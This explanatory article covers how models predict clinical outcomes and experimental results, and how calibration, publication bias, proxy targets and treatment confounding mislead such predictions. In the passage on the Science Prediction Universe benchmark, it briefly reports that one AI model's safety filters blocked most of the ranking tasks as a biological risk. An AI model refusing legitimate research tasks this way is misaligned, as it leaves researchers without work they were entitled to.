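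The two studies are compatible. Turtel and colleagues did not test a specialised model, so the near tie between their model and GPT-5 could mean that both were good or that both fell well short of what the data allow. The models in their study also received notes in which doctors and nurses had already interpreted the measurements, while GPT-5.1 received mostly numbers. A nurse who writes that a patient is struggling to breathe and may need a ventilator has done part of the forecasting.

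Both datasets consist of measurements, so the kind of input cannot explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse on sepsis than on death. A likelier reason is that medical writing describes at length which signs suggest that a patient is dying, but probably contains much less about how measurements differ between patients who will develop sepsis within six hours and other intensive care patients. A specialised model can learn such differences from thousands of cases, and so can a small language model, as TRIAGE's 53.8 shows.

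An earlier benchmark also found that the gap depends on the outcome. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, compared 15 language models with six standard statistical models on intensive-care records. These are the best AUCs of each type on MIMIC-III:

| Outcome | Language models | Statistical models |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Hospital stay of over 14 days | 0.71 | 0.86 |
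| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Most of the language models scored below 0.5 on return to hospital, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that 27% of the patients died in hospital. If the benchmark counts them as patients who did not return, a model that predicts more admissions for sicker patients will rank many of them among the most likely to return. The statistical models could learn this labelling from the training records, but the language models had no information about it.

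Newer models have replaced all of these general models, and the gaps may have narrowed. But a hospital that wants sepsis alerts still can't rely on a model's results for predicting death. It would have to test how well the model and one trained on outcomes predict sepsis in the same patients.

### Reasoning that ends in a verdict

Jang and colleagues also found that reasoning can spoil a risk estimate. They asked gpt-oss-120b whether each of 3,228 patients would die in hospital and read the probability of its answer token. When the model answered at once, the probabilities were widely spread. When it reasoned first, it gave one of the two answers a probability of at least 99.98% for every patient. In 72% of cases, the reasoning had ended with a verdict, such as "the patient is likely to die", and the answer repeated it.

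TRIAGE avoids this by writing separate reasons for survival and for death, with no verdict, before the answer token. Turtel and colleagues' model also reasons first but then writes a probability, so a conclusion that death is likely can still be followed by either 60% or 90%. The model's low calibration error suggests that reasoning doesn't harm calibration when the reward depends on that probability.

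### When developers exaggerate a rare outcome

Training on outcomes doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities. Most serious outcomes are rare, so developers often show the model extra examples of them or give those examples more weight in the loss. If each case in which the event happened counts *w* times, the log score is highest when the model states

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

With *w* = 10, a true risk of 2% becomes 17%. The ranking stays the same because *p* still rises with *q*, but the probabilities are wrong. The observers in the coin example introduced the same error by skipping half of the tails, which is equivalent to counting every heads twice. With *q* = 0.6 and *w* = 2, the formula gives 0.75.

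In the first stage of training, Jang and colleagues gave TRIAGE extra examples of the rarer outcome, which may be why its average calibration error was still 0.180 afterwards. In the second stage, they applied the log score to its answers and rewarded reasoning that led to higher predicted risks for patients who had the outcome than for those who did not. The calibration error fell to 0.038, while the AUPRC rose only from 55.3 to 57.4.

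Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *CURA*. They trained BioGPT, a small medical language model, on hospital notes, giving extra weight to rare outcomes. They then added a penalty for confident mistakes and another that pulls each estimate towards the outcome rate among similar patients. For death within 30 days, the Brier score improved from 0.064 to 0.038, while the AUC rose only from 0.881 to 0.890.

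### World events and hurricanes

The same kind of training works with any question whose answer will later be known. Turtel and colleagues had already used it to forecast supply-chain disruptions. Testing the forecasts is difficult because a model may have read the answer to a question about last year's election, or may find it through a web search, while questions about next year's election take a year to resolve. The benchmark *ForecastGym* (2026) uses unresolved questions in a form that researchers can replay later, while *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses questions about past events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the Brier score to grade forecasts on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities.

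Google DeepMind's hurricane model learns from weather data, so it does not depend on what people choose to write. Forecasters can check each prediction against the storm's path within days. Satellites track a hurricane even if nobody reports it, but a disease enters a patient's record only after someone diagnoses it.

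## Predicting the results of scientific experiments

Laboratories spend months on experiments that fail, so a program that could predict the results would save them a lot of work. A language model has processed far more research papers than any scientist could read, but those papers don't contain the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, and they cover only the experiments that somebody chose to publish.

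### The less surprising abstract

An early test, BrainBench, uses next-token prediction directly. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built it for *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. They wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, a brain region's activity might decrease instead of increasing. Neuroscientists had to pick the real abstract. For each language model, the researchers computed the perplexity of both versions and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

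Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is lower for text that surprises the model less. Suppose both versions have T tokens and share the first m, which cover the background and methods. Those tokens add the same amount to both totals, so the model picks the original, *x*, over the altered version, *x′*, if

$$\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\;>\;\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\ln p(x'_t\mid x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1}).$$

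The test therefore compares how probable the model finds each result, given the methods.

The models picked the real abstract from 200 pairs 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on a question were right 66.2% of the time. Base models did better than their chat versions, which makes sense because the test depends on the text distribution, and post-training moves a model away from it.

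Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts by looking for passages that a model predicts easily but an ordinary compression program can hardly shrink. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign of memorisation, but the abstracts did not. This check is weak for scientific papers, because papers known to be in a model's training data often looked the same as papers known to be absent. A second test is more convincing. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test abstracts and all preprints, and it also beat the experts. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones.

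The models did much worse when they received only the sentences with the altered results, so most of their success came from using the rest of the abstract rather than from detecting clumsy editing.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. The probability of a whole text is the same whether it is predicted forwards or backwards, so a perfect predictor would rank each pair of abstracts the same way in both directions. But a model trained on reversed text processes the results before the methods. A high score therefore shows that a model has learned which methods and results go together in neuroscience papers, but it need not have worked out the results from the methods.

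The models were right more often when the difference in perplexity between the two versions was larger. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but a difference in perplexity is not a probability, so the result shows only that the difference helps to rank a model's choices by reliability.

### Experiments on what people say

Social scientists often test a message by showing it to one group of people, showing another group something else, and asking both the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the effect of the message. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 such experiments from the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The experiments used nationally representative samples and were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans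 in advance.

Ashokkumar and colleagues described invented Americans to GPT-4, gave it the same messages and questions that the real participants received, and had it predict how each invented person would respond. They then compared the invented groups in the same way as the real ones. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different collection of 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

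The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it. It was lower in a second collection, of 15 megastudies with 606 effects in all, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found a similar match in a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5.

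GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Its estimates in the 70 experiments were around twice the real effects, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study. Like the c-index, a correlation stays the same if every estimate doubles, so it doesn't reveal this kind of error.

The error matters when researchers decide how many people to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study needs about 1,570 people in each group. A researcher who expected an effect of 0.2 would recruit about 390 per group and have only a 29% chance of detecting the true effect of 0.1.

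Assistants may exaggerate effects partly because they tend to give the typical answer. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 45% to 55%. If every simulated person gave the majority's answer, support would rise from 0% to 100%, ten times the real effect. A weaker tendency could still double the effect. Stanford (2025) reports that language models simulating people often give less varied answers than real people do.

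Survey experiments suit language models unusually well. The message being tested is text, so the model receives everything the participants read. The outcome is what people say, which is also what much of the model's training text records. The distribution of text is therefore closer to the distribution of events than in most of science. Some errors also cancel when the model predicts a difference between two groups. If the simulated participants are 10 points too favourable to vaccination whether or not they have read a message, the predicted effect of the message is still correct.

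Results that depend on several factors at once are harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a message might persuade young people but annoy older ones.

### Experiments on matter and cells

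The outcome of an experiment in physics, biology or chemistry depends on things that don't read or write. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments from papers that first appeared after March 2025. For each question, the model was given the set-up and had to predict the result. Some questions were multiple-choice, while others required an explanation or a number within a range that experts considered acceptable. The researchers turned off web search so that models could not look up the papers.

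The 15 models were right on 14% to 26% of the questions. Human experts, answering questions in their own fields, were right on about 20%. The experts did worst in chemistry, at 9%. These scores are not directly comparable with BrainBench scores, because BrainBench offers two options, one of which is always correct, so guessing earns 50%. When Sehwag and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions without the options, almost every model's accuracy fell. Scientists planning an experiment rarely have a short list of possible results that is certain to include the right one.

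The experts and the models rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' ratings were a much better guide to which predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest, while the models' accuracy stayed at around 20% at every rating. Since the experts were right on only 20% of the questions overall, they can have given the top rating to no more than about a fifth of them.

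Yet the models were more accurate on the questions that the experts rated as feasible to predict. They could predict some of the predictable results, but their own ratings did not identify which ones. A laboratory using these predictions would do better to let its scientists decide which to rely on.

The models also had trouble choosing relevant knowledge. Adding background facts selected by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, and facts already in the models' knowledge also helped. When the models wrote their own background first, accuracy usually fell.

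In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard for Scale AI's *SciPredict* with 25.3%, but the leaderboard did not include models from later that year. For newer models, the most informative test is *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which requires models to rank experiments instead of predicting exact results. A model might have to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, each with a different additive, from highest to lowest yield. The models had up to eight hours and could run simulations and search the web, but the rules prohibited looking up the results.

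The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured ranks. Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *n* is the number of experiments and d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the two ranks of experiment *i*. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. With four experiments, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score on the 100 tasks from published papers, 0.478 after adjustment for which tasks each model completed. It completed only 44, because its safety filters blocked most of the others as a biological risk. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431. Across all the models, a typical run scored 0.40 and put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Tu and colleagues chose most of these tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly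 by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. They also avoided results that simply rise or fall with one quantity, such as a concentration. The average score is therefore a poor guide to how predictable an ordinary experiment is.

Another 16 tasks came from unpublished laboratory work, and the researchers did not use model scores to choose them. Twelve of the 13 systems (12 models, one run at two levels of effort) ranked these experiments better than chance, but their accuracy depended on what the laboratory measured. In one series, chemists dissolved the same lithium salt in different solvents, as in a battery. All 13 systems ranked the solutions by electrical conductivity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. The chemists also measured the range of voltages that solutions of this kind can withstand. On that ranking, the 12 systems with a score got between −0.55 and 0.07, so most did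 no better than guessing.

Using more models or more computing time does not solve this. The systems' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right. GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort level as at medium, but its score did not improve.

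### Ranking hypotheses without knowing their probability

A researcher deciding whether to run an experiment also needs to know how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate such probabilities for biological hypotheses, such as that a drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one kind of cancer cell. They gave models up to 16 results from other experiments and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

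Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. On average, their stated probabilities were too low.

The design of the test may explain part of this. Igoe and colleagues made half of the hypotheses true, although the databases they drew on were not evenly split. A model's probabilities would be low if they reflected an assumption that most drugs have little effect on most genes, and such probabilities could be more accurate in a real laboratory than in the test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their ranking worse.

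Igoe and colleagues then used proper scoring rules to train an open model, Qwen3, on the outcomes. The best version reached an AUC of 0.82 and a Brier score of 0.177. To see whether this training would help in a new field, they trained the model on two kinds of biological data and tested it on a third. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. The carryover may be partly an artifact of the test, since half of the hypotheses in each field were true. Training on outcomes can improve a model's calibration, but ranking hypotheses still requires knowledge of the field.

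### The experiments that nobody publishes

Researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that finds nothing. This publication bias is a form of reporting bias, and it can mislead a model even if every published paper is honest and accurate.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 treatments, of which 200 work. Their experiments detect 160 of the 200. They also give a false positive for 5% of the other 800, which is 40. In total, 200 experiments find an effect and 800 do not. Now suppose that journals publish 90% of the positive results and 20% of the negative ones:

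| Result | Experiments | Published papers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect found | 200 | 180 |
| No effect found | 800 | 160 |
| Share that found an effect | 20% | 53% |

A model that matches how often the papers report an effect gives the next experiment a 53% chance of finding one, when the real chance is 20%. A laboratory that ran every experiment with a predicted chance above 50% would run all of them, and four out of five would find no effect. Training the model on more papers would only bring its prediction closer to 53%.

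Publication bias also inflates effect sizes. Suppose a treatment has a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and many laboratories test it with 50 people in each group. Their estimates will vary widely by chance, and only about one in six will exceed 0.39, the approximate threshold for statistical significance. If journals publish only those studies, the average published effect will be about 0.5, two and a half times the real one. Inflated effects in the literature could be another reason why GPT-4's predictions were too large, though Ashokkumar and colleagues' results don't establish the cause.

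A test made from published papers can't reveal this problem, because its questions were selected in the same way as the training data. In the example, a model that always predicted an effect would be correct for 53% of the published experiments but only 20% of all experiments. BrainBench reduces the problem by often reversing a result instead of removing it, since journals may be equally willing to publish an increase or a decrease, but it still includes only experiments that led to a paper.

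Predictions are better tested against results that haven't been selectively reported. Preregistration helps because researchers who have recorded which comparisons they will make can't quietly drop the disappointing ones. The unpublished part of Tu and colleagues' benchmark also helps because its rankings include the conditions that worked badly as well as those that worked well. For the published part, they accepted only studies with complete measurements for every experiment, partly to guard against selective reporting. This requirement keeps a study's failed conditions in the benchmark, but it can't add studies that were never published.

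### When a computer can check the answer

Mathematicians can avoid most of these difficulties by writing proofs in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. The check doesn't depend on how often people have written something similar, or on whether a journal would publish it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found the proof with the company's model Claude. The day after the release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

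A checker makes even an unreliable model useful. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being right, independently of the others. Among 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%,$$

and the checker will find it. The model doesn't need to know in advance which attempt will succeed. People do still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what they intended, because the checker can verify only the statement it receives.

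*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) compares testing candidates in mathematics and biomedicine. If 500 candidates each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is the same in both fields, but finding a working drug among them requires 500 experiments. Checking a mathematical candidate takes almost no time or money, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Developers can also use a proof checker as a reward in training and run it millions of times, which they could not do with a clinical trial.

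Luo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their method, choosing the less surprising abstract, might help less in mathematics, because mathematicians rely more on deduction than on patterns in noisy data. That may still be true of this method, but a proof in Lean does not have to look likely, because the computer checks the reasoning directly.

### Which results a model can predict

Without a checker, prediction works best when the literature contains many similar cases and the same few factors decide the result each time. For example, how well a battery's salt solution conducts electricity depends largely on how easily the ions move through the solvent and how well the solvent separates them, and chemists have published these properties for common solvents. The voltage range also depends on reactions at the electrode surfaces, which can vary with the materials and how chemists measure them.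 Tu and colleagues' scores do not prove that this explains the difference, but this explanation fits their finding that models often calculated something convenient that did not determine the result.

The number of possible combinations also explains why interactions are harder to predict than main effects. Ten factors have ten main effects but 45 pairs that could interact, and published experiments cover a much smaller share of the pairs than of the individual factors. A model can learn from text that a certain solvent speeds up many reactions, yet have no evidence about how that solvent behaves with a new catalyst.

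Chance also limits how accurate a prediction can be. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates this limit for experiments in AI research, where models had to predict a proposed experiment's score. The researchers repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training, to see how much the scores varied. Current models have closed half of the gap between the error from simply reusing the last score and the lowest error that this variation allows. Few biological experiments are as cheap to repeat, so when a model predicts one poorly, it is often unclear whether the model lacked knowledge or the result was unpredictable.

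Predictions that are only somewhat better than chance can still help researchers decide what to try first. In the survey experiments, combined forecasts from GPT-4 and humans were more accurate than either alone, according to Bickley. A ranking of possible drugs can also save work if the best candidates tend to be near the top and researchers test them in the laboratory before anyone relies on the result.

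A recent chemistry project shows why the test is still necessary. *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the company Molecule.one used Gemini 4 Argon and its own software to look for a new reaction that could help make drugs. The system planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists reviewed and corrected the plan. Most of the first experiments failed because two starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment without the problematic ingredient worked. After the team replaced that ingredient and changed the conditions, 37 of the next 96 attempts produced the desired compound.

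## Pneumonia and asthma: when a correct prediction is the wrong guide to treatment

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this rule described a true pattern in the records. Because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, hospitals usually put these patients straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

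A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the other models, and it had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma but had no way to find out what else it had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received prompt care. The researchers therefore chose a simpler model that they could inspect.

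Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients to train a more accurate model that people can still read and edit. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect early or aggressive care explains those patterns too. The data could not confirm this, because none of the 46 facts about each patient described the treatment that followed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, even the doctors on the original project said only that intensive care was probably the reason.

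Caruana (2022) considers the model good for health insurers, who need to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

### Risk under usual care and risk under a different treatment

Suppose 10,000 people have pneumonia, and doctors decide who gets intensive care by asthma alone, and otherwise at random.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
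|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Without asthma | Intensive | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 8,000 | 960 | 12% |

Overall, 7.5% of the patients with asthma die, compared with 11.1% of the others. A model that predicts these figures is perfectly calibrated. But under either kind of care, patients with asthma are more likely to die than patients without it. If doctors gave all 1,000 patients with asthma ordinary care, about 300 would die instead of 75.

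In this example, the risk that a model learns from the records is an average over treatments,

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(Y_t=1\mid x),$$

where *x* is what the model knows about the patient, *Y* = 1 means death, and *Y<sub>t</sub>* is what would happen under treatment *t*. For asthma, the average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. The weights, 0.9 and 0.1, describe what doctors did in the past. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs the 5% and the 30% separately.

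The difference between them is the treatment effect. Intensive care lowers the risk by 25 percentage points for patients with asthma and by 8 points for the others, so the patients with the lower recorded risk benefit about three times as much. Survival estimates for cancer have the same limitation. They are based on people who received whatever treatments their doctors chose, so they don't show how much longer a patient would live with chemotherapy than without it.

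### Predicting costs instead of illness

A model can also predict an outcome that only stands in for the one people care about. Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex illnesses, and use commercial software to choose which patients get it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

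The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for one year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5%, care for Black patients cost an average of $35,541, and care for White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on barriers to care and on how doctors treat Black patients. Costs reflect the care people received, so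 an accurate prediction of costs understates the needs of anyone who receives less care than they should.

The researchers then trained three new models the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients with the top 3% of scores from each model.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
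| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. In a separate simulation with the original tool, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which cannot be known in advance, so the models that predicted illness are a better guide to what a different target could achieve.

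The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores would have had. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but had the tool predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients whom the programme would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, some patients are so ill that extra nursing makes little difference.

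### A prediction that makes itself true

Once doctors act on a prediction, they can change the outcome that researchers later use to check it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate this with radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts that people with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though radiotherapy works better against fast-growing tumours.

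Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours. The hospital used to treat everyone, but now it treats only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is at least 50%. The model predicts a 60% chance for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

| Tumour | Predicted survivors | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors under the new rule |
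|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Under the new rule, 20 fewer people live six months, yet the model seems to discriminate better because its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. With only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors given the higher prediction and the share of non-survivors given the lower one. Before the change, both shares were 60 out of 100. Afterwards, they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120.

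Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen even if a treatment helps every group. In their simplified setting, there are two groups, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If it now treats only the group with the better outlook, a higher AUC means that the change did harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, but that patients benefited if it used to treat no one. The hospital can't tell from the AUC alone which has happened.

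Checking calibration would show that something had changed, since the model predicted that 40 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 did. But retraining the model on the new records would lower its prediction to 20% and make withholding radiotherapy look even more reasonable. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a similar hypothetical case. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for certain transplant patients, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining, it predicts a 0% chance for such patients.

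A useful model can also become badly calibrated when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 patients will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure under usual care. Doctors treat all 100 early and only 10 have one, so the model appears to overestimate the risk fourfold. A hospital that judged the model by its calibration might switch it off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can stay perfectly calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatment only if the treatment does not change, or changes only where the change does not affect the outcome.

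This problem does not arise when a forecast cannot affect the outcome, as with a hurricane's path. In medicine, though, a prediction may be impossible to check even if it did not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some predictions change only how an outcome comes about. If doctors stop treatment because a model predicts death, the patient's death fits the prediction whether or not treatment could have helped. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving such deaths less weight in training and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. That leaves less data, and the treated patients may have been healthier in ways the records omit.

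### Asking a model "what if we treat?"

Developers could add treatments to the model's input and compare its forecasts with and without each one. This would work for the invented pneumonia patients, because their doctors considered only asthma when choosing treatment. But real doctors usually give more treatment to sicker patients.

Suppose a drug halves the risk of death, from 40% to 20% for severe cases and from 10% to 5% for mild ones. There are 1,000 patients of each kind, and doctors give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 185 die, compared with 130 of the 1,000 untreated. A model trained without data on severity will predict a higher risk of death for patients who get the drug. Researchers call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment also affects the outcome.

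*TWICE* describes a medical event model with this kind of problem. The researchers trained it on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients. Without training for any particular task, it predicted 19 outcomes about as well as the best of 144 specialised models, with an average AUC of 0.84. To ask what a treatment would do, the researchers added an order for it to a patient's record and had the model simulate what came next.

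The simulations correctly predicted all four side effects that the researchers had chosen in advance. An order for pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should have made no difference, barely changed the forecasts. But for the measurement that doctors were trying to correct, a drug with the opposite effect moved the forecast in the same direction as the right drug. The model seems to have treated the order as a sign of the patient's condition. Side effects are easier to learn from records because doctors rarely prescribe a drug for its side effects.

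*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) reports more encouraging results for HealthFormer, a model that simulates the effects of treatments on measurements such as cholesterol, blood pressure and weight. Its predictions matched the direction of the effect in published trials in all 41 comparisons, and the predicted size fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 30. Agreement on direction is weak evidence if most of the treatments worked, because a model that always predicted a benefit would do almost as well. An opposite treatment, as in TWICE, is a harder test.

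Language models also get information about treatments from reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, and from medical advice that takes those trials into account. Their training text also describes asthma as a danger in pneumonia, so on this question it may be a better guide than a record of who died.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested how much models know about treatments, using results from a public registry of clinical trials. Each model had to predict the difference in outcome between patients who received a treatment and those who received a placebo or another treatment. It did this once with a description of the treatment and once without. Koyun defines interventional skill as

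$$1-\frac{\text{squared error with the treatment shown}}{\text{squared error with the treatment hidden}},$$

so a model that gains nothing from knowing the treatment scores zero. The table covers 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, from trials that posted their results in 2023 or later. The middle columns show how much lower each model's error was than that of always predicting the average effect from earlier trials.

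| Model | Error reduction, treatment hidden | Error reduction, treatment shown | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |

The statistical model predicted better without information about the treatment. Sonnet 5 did use that information, and its prediction changed sign in 86% of comparisons when Koyun swapped the two groups' descriptions. But most of its accuracy came from other information, such as the disease and how the trial measured success. For the two smaller language models, the gain from including the treatment was barely distinguishable from zero.

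The score of 0.20 may understate what Sonnet 5 knows about treatments, because the rest of a trial's description often hints at the drug. With the drug hidden, a language model could still name the drug's class 45% of the time. But some of the results may have been in the training data. Koyun could rule this out only for Llama, on 217 comparisons from trials that ended after Llama's training data did. Llama scored 0.01 on these, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to show whether memorised results had helped it on the other comparisons. A trial reports the average effect on its participants, so even a model with a perfect score might not be able to tell which patients a drug would help.

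### What the missing information costs

A randomised trial of the drug in the example would put similar numbers of severe and mild cases in each group. About 12.5% of the treated patients and 25% of the untreated ones would die, which would show the drug's real effect. Such trials are slow and expensive, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care is usually unethical. No hospital would decide at random whether to send home a pneumonia patient with asthma. To learn how the effect varies between patients, researchers also need large trials with detailed information about each participant.

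Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect from ordinary records instead. If the records include severity, *s*, they can calculate the death rate under each treatment separately for severe and mild cases, then average the rates over all patients:

$$P(Y_t=1)=\sum_s P(Y=1\mid t,s)\,P(s).$$

This gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% with the drug and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% without it. These match the trial's results at far lower cost, but they depend on two assumptions. The first is that some patients of each kind received each treatment, which researchers can check. The second is that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which researchers cannot confirm from the records alone. If doctors judged severity by how a patient looked and never wrote it down, the calculation would still make the drug seem harmful. Tests with harmless or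 opposite drugs can expose such gaps, but passing them does not prove that the records are complete.

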